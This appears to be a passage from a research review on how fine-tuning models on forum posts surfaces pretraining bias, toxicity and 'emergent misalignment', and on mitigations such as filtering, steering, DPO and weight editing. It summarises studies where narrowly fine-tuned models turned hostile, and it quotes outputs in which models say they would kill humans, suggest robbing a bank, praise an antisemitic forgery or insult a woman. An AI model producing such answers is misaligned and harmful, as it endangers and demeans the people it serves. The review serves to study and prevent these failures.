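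In a further test, the reward model also received each comment's community and posting time. This made its predictions of Reddit scores more accurate but made the trained models worse. Falcon-1B's toxicity rose to 0.100, compared with 0.058 originally and 0.041 with the simpler reward. The paper reports a toxicity of −0.018 for Pythia-1B, which is impossible for an average of scores between 0 and 1. Either that figure is a mistake or the scores measure something other than plain toxicity, so the small differences in the table deserve some caution.

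### GPT-EA-Forum: a hobby project on a mild forum

Most people who train models on forum posts aren't studying bias. In 2022, a developer using the name JoyOptimizer trained GPT-EA-Forum on posts from the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its forum is polite and well moderated, and its users like long arguments. It is much more like the invented model railway forum than /pol/. JoyOptimizer wanted to describe how the community thinks, not how it ought to think, and to let people learn about effective altruism by talking to a model.

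In a discussion of which texts to include, JoyOptimizer's developer noted that GPT-3 was trained mainly on a web crawl, where people tend to write for attention, whereas about a third of GPT-J's training text was academic. The developer was in effect guessing that a base model's pretraining would affect the finished product. Training two base models on the same forum posts and comparing them would have tested this.

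Another of JoyOptimizer's models is an accidental example of what can carry over from pretraining. JoyOptimizer had fine-tuned davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, on a Twitter account to produce self-deprecating jokes. The tweets did not discuss effective altruism, but when JoyOptimizer prompted the model with "effective altruism is", it produced repeated attacks, including "rich kid hobbyism pretending to be a moral imperative". JoyOptimizer was surprised and concerned, and wrote that the model's remarks on the subject were always critical.

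The model must have learned what effective altruism is, and probably the usual complaints about it, before it was fine-tuned on the tweets. The mocking tone could have come from the jokes. Fine-tuning would then have brought out something from pretraining that the tweets did not contain. But JoyOptimizer quotes only three outputs and doesn't show how the original davinci completed the same sentence. If davinci's completions were already scathing about effective altruism, the tweets contributed little.

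GPT-EA-Forum has the same gap. JoyOptimizer asked forum members to suggest test prompts for tracking progress between versions, but mentions no test for bias or toxicity. Testing the finished model for these would be most informative about pretraining when the forum is mild, as it is here, because the posts contain so little abuse to learn. Leaving out such tests is normal for a hobby project, and a mild forum makes them seem unnecessary.

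A basic test would not be expensive. The developer could give the base model and the forum model the same prompts, several times each, and compare the replies with one fixed version of a classifier. By a standard rule of thumb, the number of replies needed from each model is about

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average share of toxic replies and d is the difference to detect. To notice an increase from 2% to 4%, p is 0.03 and d is 0.02, so each model would have to write about 1,160 replies. That is less than a tenth of what each of Wald and Pfahler's models wrote. Splitting the replies between groups would require more, and so would a second training run to check for luck. Some of the prompts should concern people the forum hardly ever mentions. Questions about malaria nets would mostly test what the model learned from the forum, while questions about Jews, gay people or female mechanics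 would be more likely to expose what it had brought from the web.

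## How narrow data can bring out behaviour learned in pretraining

JoyOptimizer's joke-writing model attacked effective altruism, although its training tweets never discussed the subject. That case rests on three outputs, but larger controlled experiments have since produced similar results. Their training data is narrow and sometimes harmless, yet the fine-tuned models behave badly on subjects the data doesn't mention. A popular explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people in pretraining, and fine-tuning makes it write like one of them. The spread of bad behaviour is well documented, but this explanation is harder to prove. The clearest results also come from AI-written training data, not forum posts.

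### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code. The model also became hostile in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The examples expressed no wish to hurt anyone, but the trained model sometimes wrote that it would kill humans or wanted to take over the world.

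The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions and 6% on a set of 48. Betley and colleagues had fixed the set of 48 in advance but picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting, so 6% is the fairer estimate.

A control model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so the cause wasn't simply training on code. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), if the users in the training examples ask for insecure code, the model learns to write the same flawed code but doesn't become hostile elsewhere. The request makes writing flawed code a case of following instructions rather than a possible sign of malice.

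Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. Correct advice had no such effect. When the researchers mixed the two, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. Many forums contain a lot of bad advice, although GPT-4o itself generated the wrong answers used in this study.

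### The "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o

To find out what had changed inside the model, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that approximates the model's internal state h as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a feature, and its activation a measures how strongly the feature is present. Nearly all the activations are zero at any moment, so researchers can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it. The team trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the important features to form in pretraining.

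They ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose. They then tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a multiple of one feature to the internal state while the model writes:

h′ = h + αd

Adding the ten features that stood out made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned versions behave better. The coefficient α sets the strength of the addition or subtraction.

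To interpret the strongest feature, the team looked at which documents in WebText, GPT-2's training data, activated it. The feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Several other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. This search can identify the kind of text that activates a feature, but not the pages GPT-4o learned it from.

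A small amount of further training reversed the effect. Training on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

Testing a model only on ordinary questions may overstate how well further training has removed its misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good assistant behaviour. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions only 0.1% of the time. Some of the misalignment returned, at a low rate, when an opening instruction made the prompts resemble the original coding data.

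Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The researchers then searched a million Common Crawl pages for those that activated the features most, and found mainly blogs and opinion posts on political or moral subjects, and fan pages about fictional characters.

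### Economics, music and political opinions

Insecure code and bad medical advice are harmful in themselves, but Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used data that a company might choose with good intentions. One dataset contained free-market answers to 200 economics questions, written in dry academic prose, and another contained left-leaning answers to the same questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote the answers under instructions not to mention parties or politicians, and every dataset passed OpenAI's moderation check.

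After fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on each dataset, the researchers asked it about other subjects, such as criminal justice and medicine. A separate copy of GPT-4.1 placed each answer on a political scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table shows how far the average score moved from the original model's, so a negative number is a shift to the right.

| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
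|---|---|---|
| Free-market economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Practical business questions, right-leaning | 62 | −0.135 |
| Practical business questions, left-leaning | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice stressing structural causes | 50 | +0.152 |

Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Judges from three other model families gave nearly the same pattern of scores. The direction of the shifts is more certain than their size, because they were much smaller on an outside survey of political opinions, where the partisan score went from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-leaning training and to +0.07 after left-leaning training.

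Some answers were extreme. When asked about Black people, the free-market model replied that "remaining disparities primarily reflect differences in acquired skills and preferences" rather than continuing discrimination. The model trained on right-leaning business questions wrote that the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, "hit a nerve". The left-leaning economics model argued that redistributing power typically requires violence or a credible threat of it.

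Graham and colleagues also wrote 85 prompts to draw out hard-right views and 85 to draw out hard-left ones, and scored how extreme the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model averaged 0.09 on the right-wing prompts and 0.11 on the left-wing ones. The free-market model averaged 0.28 and 0.31, so its answers to left-wing prompts were just as extreme as its answers to right-wing ones. Some of the answers to left-wing prompts may have expressed right-wing views. But fine-tuning could also have made GPT-4.1 go along with leading questions of any kind, which would mean that it weakened the model's post-training rather than giving it a political identity.

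The musical datasets are closer to a hobby forum. Each contains answers to 100 conversational questions, such as which song to play on a long drive. One set favours country music and the other favours pop, indie and hip-hop. The country-music model moved to the right politically and the other moved to the left. The country-music model also scored 0.65 on the hard-right prompts, more than twice the free-market model's score. None of the answers were political, but musical taste and political views are correlated in American writing, and GPT-4.1 had presumably learned this before fine-tuning.

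Another dataset contained accurate food-safety advice written in the tone of a wellness magazine. The model fine-tuned on it was worse at challenging users' dangerous delusions, and its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, it offered sympathy instead of a correction. Its answers were also rated more credulous on many subjects, but these ratings rose by 0.27 even on the control questions, so the judge may have been reacting partly to the tone.

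### Swearing and popular tweets

A model can also change when the only difference in its training data is swearing. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, the blogger megasilverfist took factual answers about Wikipedia topics and had an AI model add swearing. Two models then screened out any answers that had also become hostile, derogatory or speculative. megasilverfist fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the roughly 2,000 answers that remained.

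An automatic judge rated many of the resulting model's answers as misaligned, but it penalised swearing even when told to ignore it. Megasilverfist therefore read the 75 worst-rated answers and considered ten clearly malicious and two merely selfish. A model trained on the original polite answers gave no malicious ones. In one of the worst-rated answers, the first model asked the user to track down a woman and described her with sexual insults. Its training answers had passed a check for hostility, so it probably learned from earlier training text to connect heavy swearing with that way of talking about women.

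This was a small project that relied on one person's judgements, but *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reports a similar effect from harmless, toilet-themed text, on the first attempt. The kind of misalignment seems to vary with the data. Megasilverfist describes the swearing model's answers as typical of someone who swears a lot, not cartoonishly evil, and later found several distinct clusters of internal directions in models misaligned by different datasets.

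In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of four small assistants on real tweets, then gave each a short round of instruction tuning. The "junk" tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and a combined total of more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The control tweets had over 100 tokens, without that much engagement. Each set held about 1.2 million tokens. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on scales from 0 to 100. The untouched model had the same instruction tuning but no tweets.

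| Test | No tweets | Control tweets | Junk tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with written reasoning (accuracy) | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Using information from long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk score on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy questionnaire | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism questionnaire | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

The control column shows that about half of the rise in psychopathy came from training on any tweets at all. The researchers also sorted tweets by quality, as judged by an AI model. With this sorting, the risk score on harmful requests was almost the same after training on junk tweets (84.4) as after training on control tweets (83.8), and both were far above the untouched model's score. This fits the earlier evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken an assistant's refusals.

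The brain rot study is weaker evidence that fine-tuning brings out pretrained behaviour. Most of the reasoning errors came from skipping steps or answering with no reasoning, and a model could learn that habit directly from short posts. Popular tweets may also be more callous than ignored ones, in which case the model could have learned callousness from them.

Unlike the misalignment in GPT-4o, the damage was hard to repair. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the junk-trained model on 50,000 general instructions, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the tweets, but its accuracy on the science questions remained 17.3 percentage points below the untouched model's. There doesn't seem to be an independent replication of the study, and the detailed results above come from one model.

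### Selecting a character or teaching a new disposition

Marks and colleagues offer a general explanation. Pretraining text has many authors and characters, so a model that predicts it well must be able to imitate all of them. Fine-tuning then makes the model more like whichever of them would have written the new examples. If the model updated its expectations perfectly, the rule would be

P(writer | posts) ∝ P(writer) × P(posts | writer)

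where P(writer) is the weight that the base model gives to one kind of writer, and P(posts | writer) is how probable the forum posts would be if that kind of writer had written them.

The model railway forum shows how this could work. Suppose the base model writes as a blunt forum regular 10% of the time and as a courteous person otherwise. The regular gives hostile answers to 20% of questions about Muslims and the courteous person gives none, so the model gives 20 hostile answers in 1,000. If the regular is only 1% more likely than the courteous person to write each railway post, about 136 posts are enough to raise the regular's share to 30%. The model then gives 60 hostile answers in 1,000, as in the original example, although no post mentioned Muslims and each character's rate of hostile answers stayed the same.

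The rival explanation is that fine-tuning gives the model a new harmful disposition. In the example, the regular would be hostile more often, or the courteous writer would become hostile too.

Several results favour the view that narrow fine-tuning selects behaviour the model already learned in pretraining. The persona features could make GPT-4o misaligned before any harmful fine-tuning, so the model already contained what it needed to write such answers. Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment by rewarding a model for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so it seems unlikely that rewards could teach a whole set of hostile attitudes from nothing.

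Graham and colleagues put five training examples in the original GPT-4.1's prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. This reproduced most of the fine-tuned model's shift on new economics questions, and it often moved answers on other subjects in the same direction but not as far. The political associations were therefore at least partly present before fine-tuning, which strengthened them. However, GPT-4.1 had been through post-training as well as pretraining, so we can't tell from this test which stage they came from.

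Another of their findings is hard to explain with the idea of a character. When asked which way to turn at a fork in the road, the right-leaning models chose "right" more often and the left-leaning models chose "left" more often. Conservatives have no reason to prefer turning right, and Graham and colleagues suggest that this particular effect is a shallow association between words. Models could learn such associations in pretraining without linking them to any imagined person.

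Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue more directly against the idea of a general evil character. They compared the original model's internal state on 822 test prompts with its state on the harmful training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to produce more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The update formula from earlier in the report predicts this pattern, because training on one context has most effect on similar ones. The correlation looks somewhat stronger than it would for single prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the best-performing layer.

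If fine-tuning selected the same evil character in every situation, its effects should resemble those of an instruction to be evil. Li and colleagues tried such an instruction on four models and found an average correlation of only −0.08, but the correlation varied widely between models. It was −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as with fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma.

They also found that different datasets can change a model in different ways. Subtracting the internal direction associated with misalignment normally makes a model behave better. But when they took this direction from a model trained on insecure code and subtracted it from one trained on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

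These results count against the idea that the model adopts a single villainous character in every context. It could still become more like a hostile forum member in threads that resemble its training posts and remain polite elsewhere, as *Conditional misalignment* also suggests. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and efficient. This fits both explanations, since either a character from pretraining or a new disposition could be easier to learn.

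A decisive test would be to remove villains, trolls and sarcastic bad advice from the pretraining text, train a new base model, and repeat the same fine-tuning. If the selection explanation is right, the new model should show much less misalignment. Vetter and colleagues describe a test of this kind but did not have the computing budget to run it.

### Model size, starting point and data format

The original result has not been replicated in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each, and compared how they completed 240 sentences. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code with both seeds, and three others did with one seed. Larger models tended to be more affected, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment. The effect usually appeared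 late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports a drop in alignment in four large models after training on insecure code. Smaller models can become misaligned too. Vetter and colleagues found misalignment rates between 17% and 35% in models with 7 to 27 billion weights after training on bad medical, legal or security advice, and Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment in all 12 of their models after bad medical advice. Megasilverfist reports reproducing the insecure-code result in Llama-3.1-8B, where Schreiber and Goldstein found almost no effect. The two studies used different test questions, which may explain the disagreement. The political shifts were also weaker in a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, where free-market economics moved the average by −0.04 and left-leaning economics by +0.09.

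The training method can matter too. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) tried LoRA ranks from 2 to 512 and found the most misalignment at around 50. A small addition to the weights may therefore change a model's general behaviour more than a larger one does.

It is less clear how much the effect depends on starting with a model already trained as an assistant. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, the models that were best aligned at the start deteriorated most, and DeepSeek's base model was less affected than its post-trained version. This suggests that some of the misalignment comes from losing the effects of earlier training. But Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on wrong advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so weaker refusals can't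 be the whole explanation. That version had still learned to be a helpful assistant, so the test doesn't show what would happen to a base model.

For models fine-tuned on forum posts, the format of the data may be the most important condition. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as computer code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Graham and colleagues found that rewriting their economics and music answers in a typical chatbot tone also weakened the political shifts.

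Vetter and colleagues tried to produce misalignment by fine-tuning models on the human-written web pages that most strongly activated the persona features. They added a matching question to each page and tidied the text without changing its meaning. The most misaligned of the resulting models gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time and incoherent answers another 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, misalignment in Gemma 3 27B reached 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Training on answers based on random pages produced 4.0% misalignment, so both the subject matter and the AI-written format contributed. The OpenAI team likewise found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

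Forum threads fall between these cases. People wrote the text, as they did the web pages, but each reply answers someone, as an assistant does. If the effect depends on the conversational format, a forum bot could pick up a hostile character from fairly harmless threads. If it depends on AI-written text, most forums would be much safer to train on, except sites like Moltbook, where AI agents write the posts.

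## What reduces inherited bias and toxicity, and at what cost

Most developers who fine-tune a model on forum posts can't change its pretraining, but they can choose a different base model, clean the posts, change the training method or correct the finished model. Any of these can lower toxicity scores, but often with side effects, such as less fluent text or worse treatment of people who write in a minority dialect. There is less evidence that they reduce stereotypes, and researchers have tested few of these methods on models trained on forum posts.

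### Filtering the pretraining text

The most direct remedy is to remove abuse before pretraining. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each on different versions of the Pile and C4, a set of pages from Common Crawl. To filter out toxic text, they removed every document that Perspective API scored above a threshold, varied from 0.95 down to 0.3.

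Models trained with stricter toxicity filters wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity and answering questions. At the strictest threshold, which left 61% of C4, average performance fell by 2.7%. The loss of training text may explain part of this drop but not all of it, because removing the lowest-quality 9% of pages raised the average by 2.5%, and removing the least toxic 8% raised it by 1.7%.

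The model whose pretraining data excluded the least toxic pages recognised toxicity best on every test set. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on the same labelled examples before testing them, so the differences came from pretraining and survived fine-tuning. Someone building a forum moderation tool may therefore want a base model pretrained on text with plenty of abuse, while someone building a reply bot may want one pretrained on text with little.

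Ordinary quality filters improved most of the models' abilities but made their output more toxic. High-quality text can still be impolite. Books, for example, had high quality scores but also the most profanity and sexual content in the Pile. Leaving books out reduced a combined measure of toxic output by 6.2%.

Removing toxic text can also reduce stereotypes. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, pretrained small models similar to BERT on about 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and similar text. Classifiers rated 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. Deleting these sentences clearly weakened the model's preference for stereotyped sentences and slightly harmed its language skills. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences affected language skills similarly but reduced bias less, so the smaller corpus does not fully explain the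 drop in bias.

The researchers also had a Llama model rewrite the toxic sentences while preserving their meaning, but this barely reduced bias. They suggest that the rewriting may have added Llama's own biases to the corpus. A simpler explanation is that the rewritten sentences were more polite but still expressed the same stereotypes.

Balancing the text also reduced bias. Trhlik and colleagues added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the corpus 59% larger. Randomly changing references to race and gender throughout the corpus reduced bias more and slightly improved performance. Each experiment took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with over 500 for an ordinary BERT. The models were too limited for realistic tasks, so the results cover only the probabilities they assigned to prepared sentences.

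### Adding abuse on purpose

If filtering out abusive text makes a model worse at recognising abuse, adding such text might make the model easier to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of C4 text plus 4chan posts, which made up 0 to 25% of the total. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups. Steering means shifting the model's internal state away from toxicity.

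| Treatment | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan posts made the base model more toxic, but it ended up less toxic than the clean model after every treatment. Li and colleagues' explanation is that more toxic examples should help the model learn a toxicity direction that overlaps less with the directions for other concepts. Directions overlap because a model represents more concepts than its internal state has dimensions. If the toxicity direction has a cosine similarity of c with the direction for an unrelated concept, moving the state by α away from toxicity also changes that concept by αc, so a smaller c reduces the side effect. Consistent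 with this explanation, simple classifiers that read the internal state identified toxic text slightly better in a model trained with 4chan posts, by about one percentage point on average.

Steering still made models worse at predicting web text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, and roughly measures how many equally likely words the model is choosing between. In the model whose training data was 10% 4chan posts, weak steering raised perplexity on web text from 13.7 to 14.2, and strong steering raised it to 25.3.

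The supervised fine-tuning row matters most for a forum model, because training on posts and replies is closer to supervised fine-tuning than to preference training. The model imitates examples, and the data contain no rejected answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the model pretrained with 4chan posts scored less than two points below the clean model, compared with 11 points below after preference training. A forum developer therefore can't expect much benefit from a base model trained on extra abusive text unless they also use preference training or steering.

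The same row is more encouraging about inheritance, because supervised fine-tuning removed the eight-point disadvantage that the 4chan posts had caused. But the fine-tuning used general instruction data, and the researchers didn't test whether forum posts would bring the toxic language back. Their models were also small, and they warn that developers would have to experiment to find the best share of toxic text for their own models.

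### Eighty carefully written answers

Fine-tuning the base model on a small set of good examples takes fewer resources. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, used 80 questions with answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history and technology. The other ten covered topics GPT-3 had handled badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies of the model on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia.

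Fine-tuning on the 80 answers reduced average toxicity in GPT-3 models of every size, from 125 million to 175 billion weights. The largest model improved most, going from the most toxic to the least toxic. Fine-tuning on the control passages reduced toxicity less. On most ability tests, the largest model stayed within 1% of its original accuracy.

Stereotypes changed in less predictable ways. In the largest model, the top word for Muslims was "Brotherhood" before fine-tuning and "Heterosexual" afterwards, while some smaller fine-tuned models still produced "Terrorism". For women, the base models' top words included a slur and a body part. The fine-tuned models favoured personality traits but also added "Tomboy".

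The test questions all concerned the sensitive topics and had the same format as the training examples, and the update formula predicts the largest effect on such questions. Solaiman and Dennison also did no further training. A developer who fine-tuned on 80 good answers and then on a million forum replies would probably lose much of the benefit, because fine-tuning on harmless data quickly undid the post-training of several small assistants. Mixing the answers into the forum data, or training on them last, seems safer.

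### Training against toxic words

As the update formula implies, polite text barely lowers the probability of a slur. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, avoid this problem by leaving toxic text in the training data and reversing its effect. The loss becomes

L = −Σ log p(ordinary token) + λ Σ log p(toxic token)

where λ, which they set to 1, is the weight of the penalty. For a toxic token with probability p, one training step lowers its score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, instead of to p as in polite text. If p is one in a thousand, the penalty pushes about a thousand times harder. The push also doesn't fade as the token becomes rarer, which may be one reason why this method can harm fluency.

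To find the tokens to penalise, the researchers use influence functions, which estimate how giving more weight to a piece of training text would change the model's output. Each token's score is

S = (g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_token

where g_token is the gradient of the loss on that token, meaning how the loss changes with each weight. The other two gradients are averages over samples of toxic and harmless text, and H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the loss. A high score means that learning the token would make toxic text more likely relative to harmless text. Coalson and colleagues penalise at most 2% of tokens.

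The table gives results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model pretrained on a billion tokens of web text. Toxicity probability is again calculated over 25 tries per prompt. Reward-augmented decoding uses a second model to steer word choices as the main model generates text.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 17.8 |
| Removing documents with banned words | 42% | 17.8 |
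| Removing documents rated toxic | 35% | 17.7 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 48% | 18.0 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 14% | not reported |
| IF-Guide | 8.5% | 23.0 |

Perplexity rose by as much as 29% in the four models that the researchers pretrained this way. When they applied the method to models that had already finished pretraining, expected maximum toxicity fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9, while perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. About 400 million tokens, roughly twice the amount of Reddit text that Wang and colleagues used, were enough for a large reduction in toxicity. These tokens came from general web pages, so forum posts might give different results.

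The classifier Detoxify both selected the toxic samples and graded the output, which may exaggerate the improvement. Pythia-1B's toxicity probability fell from 59% to 6.5% according to Detoxify, but from 56% to 23% according to a second classifier that detects subtler abuse.

Even a method that acts during pretraining may suppress toxicity without removing it. Coalson and colleagues argue that their models never learn toxic representations, but toxicity probability rose to 100% when they took the direction that separates toxic prompts from harmless ones and subtracted it from a model's internal state, so that model could evidently still write abuse.

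### Preference training and editing

Fine-tuning an assistant on non-toxic comments can make it more toxic. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, fine-tuned four assistants on 95,000 non-toxic comments from news websites, and their average toxicity rose. It also rose when they trained the assistants to imitate only the preferred answers in a preference dataset. Toxicity fell in every model when they used DPO on all 25,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

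The training text was in English and these averages cover other languages, but DPO also reduced toxicity in English. Training on non-toxic text had made GPT-2 less toxic, but GPT-2 had no post-training that this training could undo.

For stereotypes, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning on 95,000 sentences designed to counter biases reduced bias in nearly every case, usually by more than DPO on 1,100 pairs. The supervised training also made the models worse at answering questions and more likely to reply in the wrong language. DPO against toxicity made two models less fluent and a third more likely to switch languages. After one such training run, a German prompt that had previously led to abuse produced harmless text in another language.

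A developer who has found only a few bad outputs can try editing the weights directly. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, describe a program that finds where a text first becomes toxic and which word is most responsible. It tries 30 likely words in that position and sorts them into toxic and acceptable ones. One version then edits the model's last layer so that the likeliest acceptable word beats the leading toxic ones by a fixed margin m:

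[e(acceptable) − e(toxic)] · f(x) ≥ m

Here e and f are the same lists of numbers whose product gives a word's score. Other conditions preserve the model's choices in neutral text, and the program cancels any edit that noticeably raises the toxicity of the whole output. A second version edits middle layers instead.

Hsu and colleagues used 42 prompts to make the edits and 1,886 others, about gender and sex, to test them. The table shows the changes in Qwen2.5-3B.

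| Method | Bias | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | −57% | −59% | +21% |
| Full fine-tuning | −88% | −64% | +3,110% |
| FORGE, last layer | −88% | −90% | +6% |
| FORGE, middle layers | −78% | −71% | +0.1% |

Full fine-tuning on so few examples destroyed the model's ability to write. Editing did much less damage, although it raised perplexity by about 20% in the worst case among the five models tested.

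The bias figures look better than they are. The measure is

B = Σ |T̄ − T_g|

where T_g is the average toxicity of text about group g and T̄ is the average over all groups. If toxicity fell by 90% for every group, B would also fall by 90%, even though a group that had attracted twice the average toxicity would still do so. The last-layer result for Qwen is close to this case. In Llama-3.2-1B, editing the middle layers cut toxicity by 88% but bias by 99.5%, so there the groups did become more alike. The measure ignores polite stereotypes in either case.

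### Worse service for some dialects

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* found that detoxification can harm a model much more on African American English and mentions of minorities than on white-aligned English. One method, which used a toxicity classifier to adjust GPT-2's internal state as it generated text, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

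Another method used a second language model to steer word choices. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. With the steering at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Human raters found that the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject when a prompt was in African American English.

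The problem comes from the labelled comments these methods use. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and many truly toxic comments are about minorities. A model that learns to avoid text labelled toxic therefore also learns to avoid the dialect and words such as "gay". Continued pretraining on non-toxic text has the same flaw, though according to raters it was the only method that didn't make GPT-2 less fluent.

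Filtering can do similar harm before pretraining. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that filters disproportionately remove African American English, which makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. It also cites a finding that reward models are about 4% less accurate on text in this dialect, so preference training may penalise the dialect again.

### Prejudice that post-training misses

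A model can describe a group favorably and still judge its members harshly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models statements in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and similar statements in standard American English. They then asked the models what the speaker was like, without mentioning race.

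When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the models' strongest associations were all positive, but their strongest associations with speakers of African American English were all negative. The models in the study also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder trial, chose the death penalty for them more often.

The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), compares GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback. Open stereotypes were weaker and more favourable in GPT-3.5, but covert ones were not. The preprint suggests that data filters and human feedback remove open racism, while developers have no equivalent check for dialect prejudice. This fits the formula for preference training, which preserves the model's earlier odds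 between two responses when raters prefer neither. InstructGPT had shown a similar gap between the word "Muslims" and typical Muslim names.

Later models have the same problem. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness, using 2,019 pairs that expressed the same intent in the two dialects. The models rated African American English more negatively, and the gap grew when they compared the tweets side by side, as a program that ranks forum posts might. The gap did not grow consistently in other versions of Llama. All three main models are now well behind the newest ones.

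Naming the dialect widened the gap further, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that open stereotypes are favourable. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labelled the dialect of individual tweets. They also fine-tuned Llama to give both tweets in a pair the score it had given the standard version. This reduced the gap for several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement was inconsistent when it compared them side by side.

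### With one forum and an open model

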